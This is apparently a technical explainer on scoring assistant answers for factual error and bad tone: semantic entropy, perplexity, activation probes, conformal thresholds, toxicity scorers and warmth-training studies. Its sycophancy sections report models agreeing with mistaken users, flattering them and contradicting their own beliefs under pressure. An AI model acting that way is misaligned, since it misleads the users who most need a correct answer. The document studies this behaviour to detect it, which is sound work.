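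A search-based checker still measures support, but it draws on a much larger pool of sources, and its score is only as accurate as the pages it finds. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) limits its searches to reputable scientific sites such as PubMed, the World Health Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. It records each claim's probability of support before and after the search to show how much the new evidence changed the verdict. Limiting searches this way would suit the warfarin question well but would work less well for a question about last night's football, and no search helps much with unpublished facts.

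### Agreement among repeated samples

The remaining methods look for signs of error in the answering model itself. One is to ask the model the same question several times. Language models choose each word partly at random, so a model with no firm basis for an answer will often give different ones.

Simply counting different answers doesn't work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts with the same meaning. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measures disagreement between meanings instead. The method samples several answers, usually ten, and a second model checks whether pairs of answers imply each other. Answers that do so in both directions go into the same group. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is

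SE = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over all the groups.

Suppose ten samples on the warfarin question fall into three groups. Seven advise against ibuprofen unless a doctor agrees, two call it safe, and one calls it safe for a few days. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats.

Ten answers with ten different meanings give the maximum entropy, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). If all ten have the same meaning, the entropy is 0, even if they are all wrong.

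*HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by its maximum to get a number between 0 and 1, here 0.35. This number measures how much the sampled answers vary, so it is the same whether the user receives the majority's answer or the lone "safe for a few days". It therefore doesn't mean that the draft has a 35% chance of being false. To score a particular draft, a guardrail could use the share of samples that agree with it, which would be 0.7 for the majority's answer and 0.1 for the lone one.

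Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. For long answers, they split the text into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answered each question three more times, and they measured the entropy of those answers together with the claim. This works, but the number of model calls grows in proportion to the number of claims.

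The reliability of semantic entropy depends on how the answers are grouped. In one example, the method put answers that gave the exact launch date of a television service in a different group from those that gave only the year, and so wrongly reported uncertainty. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) grouped only answers that matched exactly, and semantic entropy then did little better than guessing on seven of eight datasets. On the same data, a simpler measure of agreement among samples performed best on seven of the eight, with an AUROC of up to 0.82.

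Repeated sampling can't catch an error that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 extra answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and identified the errors that appeared in every sample. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36–0.54 on these consistent errors, which is about chance level or worse, compared with 0.82–0.92 on the others. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the inconsistent errors became much rarer, while the consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. If this trend has continued, repeated sampling misses a larger share of a strong model's errors than of a weak one's.

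### The probabilities of the words

A cheaper method uses the probabilities that the model gave to each token as it wrote the answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole text, but this penalises long answers, so most methods average the logarithms instead. Perplexity is a common version:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of token i. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and higher values mean less certainty.

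Averaging uncertainty across an answer can hide one doubtful word. Suppose an answer has five tokens, four with a probability of 0.9 and one, the name of a drug, with 0.2. Its perplexity is about 1.50, compared with 1.11 if every token had 0.9. In a 50-token answer with the same single doubtful word, the perplexity is only about 1.15. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the average uncertainty with the highest uncertainty at any one token. Across eight question sets and ten models, this score performed statistically on par with methods that need several sampled answers, although it needs only one.

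These scores require token probabilities, which not every provider offers. They also mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model may give nearly all its probability to answers that tell the user to avoid ibuprofen, but split that probability between answers that begin with "No" and answers that begin with "It's best not to".

False claims that follow other false claims are harder to catch. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that a model's uncertainty rises sharply where a fabrication begins but halves within one token. Once a false statement is in the text, fluent sentences follow easily from it. Semantic entropy was also 28–34% lower on a fabrication that directly followed another than on the first in the run.

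### Confidence stated in words

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is and read the number it writes. This works with any model and takes almost no extra computation. A slightly more demanding method is to ask the model whether the answer is true and use the probability it assigns to the word "True", similar to how Han and colleagues' pipeline uses "yes" and "no".

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with 15 other detectors on 17 datasets. The table gives the AUROC of six of them for two models, on ordinary question answering and on answers based on retrieved documents. The last row is a classifier that takes the model's activations as input.

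| Method | Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | Questions, Qwen3 14B | Retrieved documents, Llama 3.1 8B | Retrieved documents, Qwen3 14B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Confidence stated in words | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Samples that support or contradict the answer | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
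| Classifier on activations (SAPLMA) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Perplexity did at least as well as the methods that need several samples, with a fraction of the computation. Semantic entropy did much worse than in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, perhaps because Li and colleagues used five samples instead of ten and a wider range of tasks. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on part of each dataset. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the labels, so some of the apparent errors may be labeling mistakes.

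The models in these tests are small, and the methods may rank differently with better models. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that the probability of "True" became more useful as models got larger.

Calibration can also be poor. In Kotte's tests, average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while the error rate ranged from 3% to 80%, depending on the task. The models were most overconfident on the tasks where they made the most errors, so an operator who trusted the scores would be misled most on those tasks.

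### Classifiers on internal activations

Probes on the answering model's activations can score truth as well as harm. SAPLMA, from 2023, trains a small classifier on activations from true and false statements. Like the harm probes, it is fast, but it needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, argue that the classifier can be very simple. In paired examples, they found that activations for hallucinated text differed from the rest mainly by a shift in one direction. Removing that direction reduced detection to chance, and a plain linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.952. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. On answers written by the models themselves, a small neural network beat the best simple classifier by 0.05–0.10, even after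 a correction that Lee and colleagues recommend. Such answers are closer to what a guardrail scores, which favours the second result. However, in one of six tests on new data, all three simple classifiers beat the network.

The main difficulty with any classifier is that it may work only on the kind of question it was trained on. Bhandari and colleagues suspect that ordinary probes learn shortcuts, such as the typical length of a correct answer. To prevent this, they add the word "True" or "False" after each answer and train the probe to detect whether the added word is right. Correct and incorrect answers appear equally often with each word, so an answer's length or style no longer helps the probe do this.

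*TriLens* (2026) instead uses how uncertain the model's next-word prediction is at each layer. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested classifiers that use individual units of the network. The table gives each detector's AUROC on the kind of data it was trained on and on other data. Each study used different data, so the drop within a row is more informative than the difference between rows.

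| Detector | Same kind of data | Other data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary probe on Gemma 2 (Bhandari and colleagues) | 0.77 | 0.65 and 0.54 |
| Probe with "True" or "False" added, same model | 0.76 | 0.74 and 0.65 |
| SAPLMA, as tested in *TriLens* | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| *TriLens* | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Individual units (*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*) | 0.78 | 0.56 |

A probe fitted to one model also works poorly on another. *CHORD* (2026) moved three kinds of detector between three models of about the same size, and their AUROC fell close to chance. An operator who upgrades the answering model should expect to retrain the probe.

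One way round this is to give the finished answer to a separate model and probe that model instead. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) call this model an observer. It reads the retrieved passages, the question and the answer but writes nothing. They average its activations from one middle layer over the words of the answer, compress the result to 512 numbers and apply a linear probe, which they trained on 15,090 labelled answers. With four different observers, the probe's AUROC was 0.879–0.894 on answers from six models, including GPT-4, whose activations outsiders can't read. Asking the same observers whether the answer contained anything unsupported gave an AUROC of only 0.418–0.728, so the activations evidently hold information that isn't reflected in the observers' own verdicts.

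The observer's score measures whether an answer is supported, not whether it is true, and its calibration depends on the share of answers that contain something unsupported. On a test set where that share was 35%, its expected calibration error was 0.073–0.088. For two answering models with a share of about 10%, F1 at a threshold of 0.5 fell to 0.40. The lower share itself explains part of this drop, but an operator would still need to recalibrate the score on real traffic.

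A second model can also help detect consistent errors, because different models tend to make different ones. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one Qwen model consistently got wrong. When Tan and colleagues added a probe on a second model, AUROC on consistent errors rose in every test. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.73 to 0.83 on science questions that the probes hadn't been trained on.

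### From claim scores to an answer score

A user receives a whole answer, so the guardrail has to combine the scores of its claims. Factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports, is a common summary. *FactCorrector* (2026) pairs it with a measure of recall, the number of supported claims divided by a target K and capped at 1. Without recall, an answer with one supported claim would score higher than a useful answer with twenty claims and one error. Recall helps in comparing models, but it does not show whether a particular answer contains an error.

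Suppose an answer has ten claims, each with a probability of 0.97 of being true. The mean of these probabilities, 0.97, is the expected share of claims that are true. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74, so roughly one such answer in four contains at least one false claim.

The difference is larger when one claim scores far below the others. If nine claims score 0.97 and the claim about warfarin scores 0.25, the mean is still 0.90, and a threshold of 0.5 would let the answer through. The product is 0.19 and the lowest score is 0.25, so applying the threshold to either would catch it. However, the product penalises long answers even when each claim is very likely to be true. The lowest score is less affected by length, but it ignores the small risks that add up over many claims.

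The product is also sensitive to calibration errors. If each of ten claims is scored 0.97 but its true probability is 0.95, the answer score will be 0.74 when it should be 0.60.

Claims in the same answer aren't independent either. In Chakrabarti's tests, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, and the ratio rose with model size. When errors cluster, they fall in fewer answers, so more answers are entirely true than you would expect from multiplying the claims' probabilities. For ten claims at 0.97, the product is 0.74. The actual chance that all ten are true must lie between 0.70 and 0.97, whatever the dependence, and clustering raises it above 0.74. An operator with enough labelled answers can avoid assuming independence by measuring how often answers with a given combined score contain an error.

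None of these rules accounts for how much a claim matters. A wrong date for ibuprofen's invention and a wrong claim about bleeding count equally in all of them. Weighting claims by their importance would require something like a harm score for each claim.

### One threshold with a guarantee

An operator might want to promise that at most 10% of the answers users receive are wrong. Conformal risk control is a way to choose a threshold that keeps such a promise. Kotte's version works as follows:

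1. Collect answers from the kind of traffic the guardrail will check, and label each one right or wrong.
2. Score every answer for factual confidence, and start with a high threshold that only the most confident answers pass.
3. Measure the error rate among the answers that pass, and add a safety margin for chance.
4. If the total is no more than the target, lower the threshold a little and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

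In the simplest version, the margin is √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of labelled answers that pass and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With δ = 0.1 and 400 passing answers, the margin is 6.1 percentage points, so meeting a 10% error target requires that at most 3.9% of those answers be wrong. With 100 passing answers, the margin is 12.2 points, which exceeds the target even if every answer is right. At these settings, a threshold needs at least 150 passing answers to qualify. Kotte also tests margins that take more account of the data and can often certify a threshold with fewer examples.

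The guarantee is that, with at least 90% probability, the expected error rate among delivered answers is no higher than the target. This covers the average over all traffic, so if medical questions are a small part of that traffic, their error rate could be far above the target without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels, including when a language model supplies them.

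A poor score doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it makes the guardrail withhold more answers. Even a perfect score can't avoid withholding some if the model makes too many errors. If a share μ of all answers is wrong and the target is α, the guardrail must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α).

If 24% of answers are wrong (μ = 0.24) and the target error rate is 10% (α = 0.10), the scorer must withhold at least 15.6% of answers. Out of 1,000 answers, a perfect scorer would withhold 156 of the 240 wrong ones and deliver the other 84 along with 760 right ones, for an error rate of just under 10%. A real scorer would withhold some right answers too. The minimum can be small for a stronger model. If 4.8% of answers contain a major error, as in OpenAI's chart for the first GPT-5 models, meeting a 1% target requires withholding at least 3.8%.

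Kotte tried the method on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. With the most efficient margin, it could certify a threshold for only 80 of them, about 11%, at targets of 20% or less. The main obstacle was the models' error rate, which was often far above the target. The models tested were open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and stronger models should qualify more often. Across five random splits of the data, only 1 of 409 certified thresholds missed its target on the test answers.

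An operator can also filter individual claims instead of whole answers. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) does this for models that describe images. It splits each description into claims, asks the same model whether each claim is true, and keeps the claims that score above a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold using 400 labelled images or fewer than 20,000 claims in all. They treated each distinct score as a possible threshold, and trying so many makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Correcting for this raised the limit on false claims from a nominal 10% to a guaranteed 17%.

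All these guarantees assume that future traffic resembles the labelled examples. Kotte tested what happens when it doesn't by setting a threshold on one dataset and using it on another, with a target error rate of 10% among delivered answers. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases, though these were severe tests because the models were wrong on 40–84% of the new questions. Continuously adjusting the threshold using the errors found in delivered answers also failed in 14 of 16. A monitor that also received the correct labels for withheld answers met the target in all 16, partly by withholding answers it couldn't certify. To maintain the guarantee, an operator therefore needs people to keep checking samples of both delivered and withheld answers.

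## Building the tone score

Bad tone covers several faults, and a scorer needs different information to detect each. The examples in the table are invented replies to the warfarin question.

| Fault | Example | What the scorer needs besides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | "Only a fool would mix those two." | Usually nothing |
| Preachiness | "You really should take your health more seriously." | The question |
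| Coldness | "No. Read the leaflet." | The question and any sign of the user's mood |
| Flattery | "You're right, ibuprofen is a smart choice!" | What the user believes, and whether it is true |
| Overstatement | "Ibuprofen is completely safe with warfarin." | How likely the claim is to be true |

### Insults, lectures and coldness

A language model can judge the first three faults from written definitions. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model six tone labels: supportive, neutral, patronizing, dismissive, moralizing and condescending. They told the model to choose the label that matched each answer's dominant tone and ignore whether the answer was correct. One of the researchers then labelled a small sample without seeing the model's choices. The researcher's labels matched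 the model's for 92% of answers from the fairness tests but only 64% of those from the security tests, which used distorted audio.

A single label loses information when an answer has two faults, such as flattering the user and then lecturing them. The six labels also don't cover flattery or overstatement. A guardrail could instead ask a separate yes-or-no question about each fault and turn each reply into a probability, as harm scorers do.

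Preachiness is harder to define than insult. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) scores whether an answer praises or criticizes the user. Across six language models, the correlation between these scores and human ratings ranged from 0.61 to 0.85. In one example, an answer scores −1 for criticism because it calls a user's plan to harm animals unethical, but most people would probably accept that criticism. An answer is preachy when it criticizes someone who has given no reason for it, so the scorer needs the question as well as the answer.

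SocioT Warmth is one measure of coldness that takes little compute. It uses GPT-2, a small and old language model, to compare how likely a text is after phrases like "My friend said" and after phrases like "The stranger said". In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested it on pairs of answers that people had rated for empathy. It picked the more empathetic answer only 31% of the time, whereas guessing should get about half right. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 80%. A small classifier that the researchers trained on about 45,000 texts reached 76%, and it should cost much less than those two models to run on every answer.

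### Why raters disagree

Shi and colleagues asked people to rate empathy from 1 to 5 and found that each rater used the scale differently. The raters mostly agreed, however, on which of two answers to the same question was more empathetic, so comparisons make better training labels than ratings do. But a guardrail usually scores a single answer, so someone still has to choose the cut-off below which an answer counts as too cold.

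Raters' beliefs also affect what they find offensive. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), raters with more traditional values were more likely to call vulgar posts offensive, with a correlation of 0.25. Raters who held more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. Raters' race did not affect their ratings of African American English, so recruiting a racially mixed group might not remove the bias.

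There may be no correct label to recover from such disagreements. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), which tests how well language models detect moralizing, therefore compares how closely models agree with people to how closely people agree with each other. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, recommend that a toxicity score reflect how many people agree. If three raters in ten find an answer preachy, its training label would be 0.3 instead of "not preachy". The tone score then clearly means the chance that a rater would object, but that chance depends on which raters the operator recruits.

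### Dialect, identity and the end of Perspective API

Perspective API, the toxicity scorer that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017, is a large-scale example of these problems. At its peak, it processed 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* confirms that the service will close after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and it offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

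Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that was likely to make people leave a discussion. The labelling instructions were looser, and let raters mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone. Hartmann and colleagues list further problems that matter to a guardrail:

- Perspective scored text without its context, and read only the first 501 characters. It would miss an insult at the end of a long answer.
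- Jigsaw scaled the scores to a set of texts that was half toxic. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean a 70% chance of toxicity in ordinary traffic, where toxic text is much rarer.
- Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users fixed versions. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number marked toxic fell by 49%, so a threshold chosen before the update would have worked quite differently afterwards.

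Perspective also mistook identity terms for abuse. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Words like "gay" appeared disproportionately often in abusive training examples, so the model learned to treat them as a sign of toxicity. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a review by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), describes a later study that found the Twitter accounts of many prominent drag queens scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The drag queens often used mock insults as a friendly way of coping with hostility.

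Dialect caused similar errors. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets. All five classifiers predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for tweets in African American English than for those in Standard American English. The labels seem partly responsible, because another study in the review found that raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they learned its likely dialect.

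Classifiers have less trouble with harmless swearing than with reclaimed slurs, which are words that members of a group use among themselves without hostility. On a set of test cases called HateCheck, four classifiers got almost all of the harmless profanity right but only about 18–40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs. Their training data presumably contained many examples of friendly swearing and few of friendly slurs.

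Newer scorers haven't fully solved this. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two current guard models, in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at separating hateful texts from similar harmless ones. Assistants mostly write in a standard dialect, so the risk is probably greatest when an answer quotes the user, matches the user's way of speaking or discusses identity. An operator can check for it by changing only the dialect or identity term in an answer and comparing the scores.

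Replacing Perspective won't necessarily remove its faults. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Guard models that take a policy as input at run time let the operator write a better definition, but the operator must then record which version of the prompt produced each score.

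### Flattery depends on what the user believes

Researchers call it "sycophancy" when an AI agrees with or flatters a user at the expense of accuracy. The problem became widely known in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. Some flattery is obvious from the wording, and a scorer can easily learn to catch it. For example, *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a user who complained of answers that open with "Absolutely phenomenal question".

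Agreement is much harder to judge, because "Yes, that's right" is sycophantic only if the user is wrong. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) writes c for the user's claim, y for the model's answer and y* for the truth. It defines agreement as genuine if y = c = y*, and sycophantic if y = c but c ≠ y*. For sycophancy, it also requires the model to answer correctly when the user expresses no opinion, since otherwise the error may just be ignorance. For example, a model that agrees with a user that 18 − 12 = 5 is sycophantic only if it answers 6 when the user expresses no opinion.

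To apply this definition, a guardrail would need the user's message, a factual scorer and a second answer to a neutral version of the question. It could often skip the second answer, because the user receives a false claim whether the cause is sycophancy or ignorance, and the factual scorer might catch the claim in either case.

A changed answer isn't always sycophantic. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's reply may contain real evidence, which makes changing the answer rational. For example, an assistant that has advised against ibuprofen should reconsider if the user replies that their doctor has approved it, but not if the user only repeats that it must be safe.

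Many questions have no agreed answer, for example whether the user was right to skip a friend's wedding. *ELEPHANT* (2025) measures sycophancy in such cases by comparing models' answers with people's. Its scorers look for signs such as validating the user's emotions, which the models did in 76% of cases, and accepting the user's framing, which they did in 90%.

The *ELEPHANT* scorers can score kindness as flattery. When *FIGS* (2026) tested them on answers from GPT-5.6 Luna, the validation scorer flagged any acknowledgment of the user's feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent answer. Deliberately cold answers passed, but most failed a separate test for appropriate validation. A guardrail that blocked answers based only on the *ELEPHANT* scores would therefore favor coldness, which is also a tone fault.

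*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) has a more useful grading rule. "I understand why you might think that" doesn't count as sycophancy if the answer then corrects the user. "You are right" followed by a correction often does, because the explicit agreement is misleading.

Another approach is to compare two answers. If a model is given each side of a quarrel separately and tells both people they are right, at least one judgment must be insincere or poorly founded. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) considers this the clearest sign of excessive accommodation. Some users run a similar test by posing as someone else. Comparing answers is useful for auditing a model, but a guardrail scoring one live answer would need to invent the other side's story and generate a second answer.

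Different tests of sycophancy can also give opposite results. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes* describes a comparison in which Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which mainly measures agreement with factual claims, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. An operator should therefore keep separate scores for agreement and for flattering language.

### Overstatement depends on how likely the claim is to be true

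Detecting overstatement requires measuring both how sure the wording sounds and how likely the claim is to be true. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, use a language model to measure how sure the wording sounds. They give it examples of hedged and confident sentences, and it scores the decisiveness of a new text from 0 to 1. On short texts, its scores had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings.

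Decisiveness was a poor guide to accuracy. One small DeepSeek model answered 76% of legal questions correctly, with an average decisiveness of 0.67 in its reasoning. On very hard expert questions, it answered only 6% correctly, but its average decisiveness was 0.68. The researchers scored the model's reasoning steps rather than its final answers, which may be worded differently.

Gani and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's words match its own certainty. If D is the decisiveness of a step and C is the model's internal confidence, they define faithfulness as

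F = 1 − |D − C|.

This is the wrong comparison for a guardrail. On the expert questions, the DeepSeek model's average internal confidence was between 0.65 and 0.73, depending on the method, so its words matched its certainty almost as well as on the legal questions. Both were far too high. A guardrail needs to compare decisiveness with p, a calibrated probability that the claim is true:

overstatement = max(0, D − p).

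Suppose the warfarin draft has a decisiveness of 0.95 and a 0.25 probability of being true. Its overstatement is the gap between them, 0.70. If the assistant instead wrote that ibuprofen "might be all right for some people", decisiveness might fall to 0.40 and overstatement to 0.15. The wording would be more honest, but the advice would still be bad. To turn the gap into a probability, an operator would need labelled examples showing how often people object to a gap of a given size.

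In the opening example, the same draft scored only 0.03 for bad tone, which is reasonable if the scorer measures manners alone. A scorer that also counted overstatement would score it much higher, but mainly because of evidence the factual score already uses.

If the guardrail has no good estimate of p, the model's internal confidence can still provide a warning. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests flagging the answer, abstaining or sampling more answers when the wording expresses much more confidence than the model has internally. It also finds that simply telling a model to reflect its internal probabilities in its wording doesn't reliably work.

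### Does a warmer tone reduce accuracy?

An operator who penalizes cold answers may also want to reward warm ones. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effects of training for warmth in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The Oxford researchers told GPT-4o to make ChatGPT's answers in 1,617 real conversations warmer without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original on trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and disinformation.

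The paper's abstract gives an increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points. The average in the main analysis is smaller, at 7.4 points on plain questions, so the larger figures presumably come from the worst-affected models and tasks. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and warmth training raised them by about 60% in relative terms. The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what the user had added to the question:

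| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Warm models therefore did worst with users who were sad or mistaken, and these users may most need a correct answer. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a test that checked only for harm would have missed the change.

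Retraining can damage a model whatever the style of the examples, so as a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and the cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the conditions. The warm models' shorter answers explained little of the gap, which was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

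Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the case against warmth was incomplete. They argued that separating the effect of warmth from that of the training conversations requires a model trained on the same conversations with no added tone. They trained three 8-billion-parameter models on 15,870 conversations from the same source in three versions: with the original answers, with warm ones, and with a tone suited to each question. On the three tests of trivia, misconceptions and medicine that both studies used, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with the original answers and 5.9 points with the warm ones, so warmth made no overall difference. The conversations seem to have caused the loss, perhaps because they were unlike the tests.

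This is strong evidence against blaming warmth for every drop that follows warm retraining, but it doesn't overturn the Oxford result. The Oxford cold control used larger models, and retraining those on the same kind of conversation did little harm unless the answers were warm. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of the medical and misconception questions, while the Oxford researchers had models write free answers. All but the smallest of the Oxford warm models did well on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so multiple-choice tests may hide the effect. Neither study trained a large model on the original answers, which would be the most informative control.

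A second experiment by Shi and colleagues is less favorable to warmth. When they trained on a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, most of the earlier damage disappeared. The exception was MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Uniformly warm training lowered honesty on MASK by 9 to 23 points in all three models. Training with a tone suited to each task always gave better results than uniform warmth. The evidence is mixed, since MASK has only 125 prompts and the warm models had beaten the original-answer models on it in the first experiment.

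#### Changing only the prompt

Shi and colleagues also tried eight sets of instructions on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B without retraining them. Four ranged from a minimal prompt that forbade emotional language to one that made emotional connection the highest priority. A fifth used the Oxford study's warmth instructions. The other three tied warmth to accuracy: one asked for warmth only on emotional topics, one put accuracy first and tone second, and one added guardrails such as "Never agree with incorrect claims to be supportive." The table shows four of the eight. Empathy is on a scale of 1 to 5, and the other figures are percentages of correct answers.

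| Test and model | Minimal prompt | Oxford warmth prompt | Accuracy first | Warmth with guardrails |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maths, GPT-4o-mini | 91.5 | 84.6 | 88.6 | 90.1 |
| Maths, Llama | 39.0 | 64.6 | 45.3 | 33.3 |
| Trivia, GPT-4o-mini | 73.2 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| Trivia, Llama | 66.4 | 69.2 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Medical exam, GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 | 73.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Medical exam, Llama | 55.0 | 42.6 | 58.6 | 61.4 |
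| Misconceptions, GPT-4o-mini | 82.0 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Misconceptions, Llama | 74.3 | 57.9 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| Empathy, GPT-4o-mini | 3.67 | 4.34 | 3.79 | 3.79 |
| Empathy, Llama | 3.47 | 4.67 | 3.78 | 3.77 |

The Oxford prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores on maths and trivia, though some of the trivia answers marked wrong may have been correct but worded differently, because the test required an exact match. Llama did much better on maths with the same prompt, perhaps because the detailed instructions helped it organize its reasoning, but much worse on the medical exam and on questions about misconceptions. The two prompts with accuracy instructions avoided most of these losses but lost most of the extra empathy. Neither eliminated sycophancy. Even with the best prompt, the models chose the answer that matched the user's stated opinion 89% and 77% of the time on questions about philosophy,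 politics and language research.

Prompting leaves the model unchanged, so a drop in accuracy can't be due to forgetting. A prompting test measures the effect of one set of instructions on one model, including side effects of the prompt's length and detail. Retraining is closer to how developers give an assistant its personality, but it needs careful controls to separate the effect of tone from the effects of everything else in the training data. Ibrahim and colleagues also tried prompting and found smaller and less consistent drops in accuracy than with retraining.

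#### Using warmth in a scorer

In the experiment closest to rewarding a warmth score, Shi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to earn a high empathy score from a judge. Its empathy rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its trivia accuracy and its honesty on MASK each fell by about 6 points. Its maths score didn't change, and its medical exam score rose slightly. The reward also included the judge's rating of each answer's accuracy, but the judge had no correct answer to compare it with. This was a single training run on one model, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

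A tone scorer that rewards warmth can lower accuracy unless something else checks the facts. This risk applies when developers train a model on the score, and probably also when a guardrail uses the score to choose among drafts, since the warmest draft may be the one that agrees with a mistaken user. A safer scorer flags clearly cold answers and gives no extra credit for warmth. The factual scorer should judge every answer separately, and its tests should include questions from users who are upset or wrong.

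## Running the scorers together and making their scores comparable

An operator who wants scores for harm, truth and tone can run a separate scorer for each or use one model for all three. The choice affects cost, delay and upkeep, and may affect the scores themselves. Either way, the operator has to adjust scores for different faults before comparing them.

### One model or several

Separate scorers can each be small and fast. IBM recommends the main Granite Guardian models for uses where moderate cost and delay are acceptable, such as monitoring and spot checks. Where cost and delay must be lower, it suggests a 38-million-parameter model that detects hate, abuse and profanity.

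An operator can also update one scorer without changing the others. In *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026) detect malicious requests with nine copies of an 86-million-parameter classifier, each fine-tuned on a different collection of examples. To cover a new kind of attack, they fine-tune one more copy, choose its threshold and add it to the group. For each request, they average the scores of a few copies picked at random. With five copies, the system missed 34% of malicious requests from sources it hadn't trained on and wrongly flagged 31% of harmless ones. Popular moderation services did worse in the same tests, but these error rates are still too high for an operator to rely on the system to block requests.

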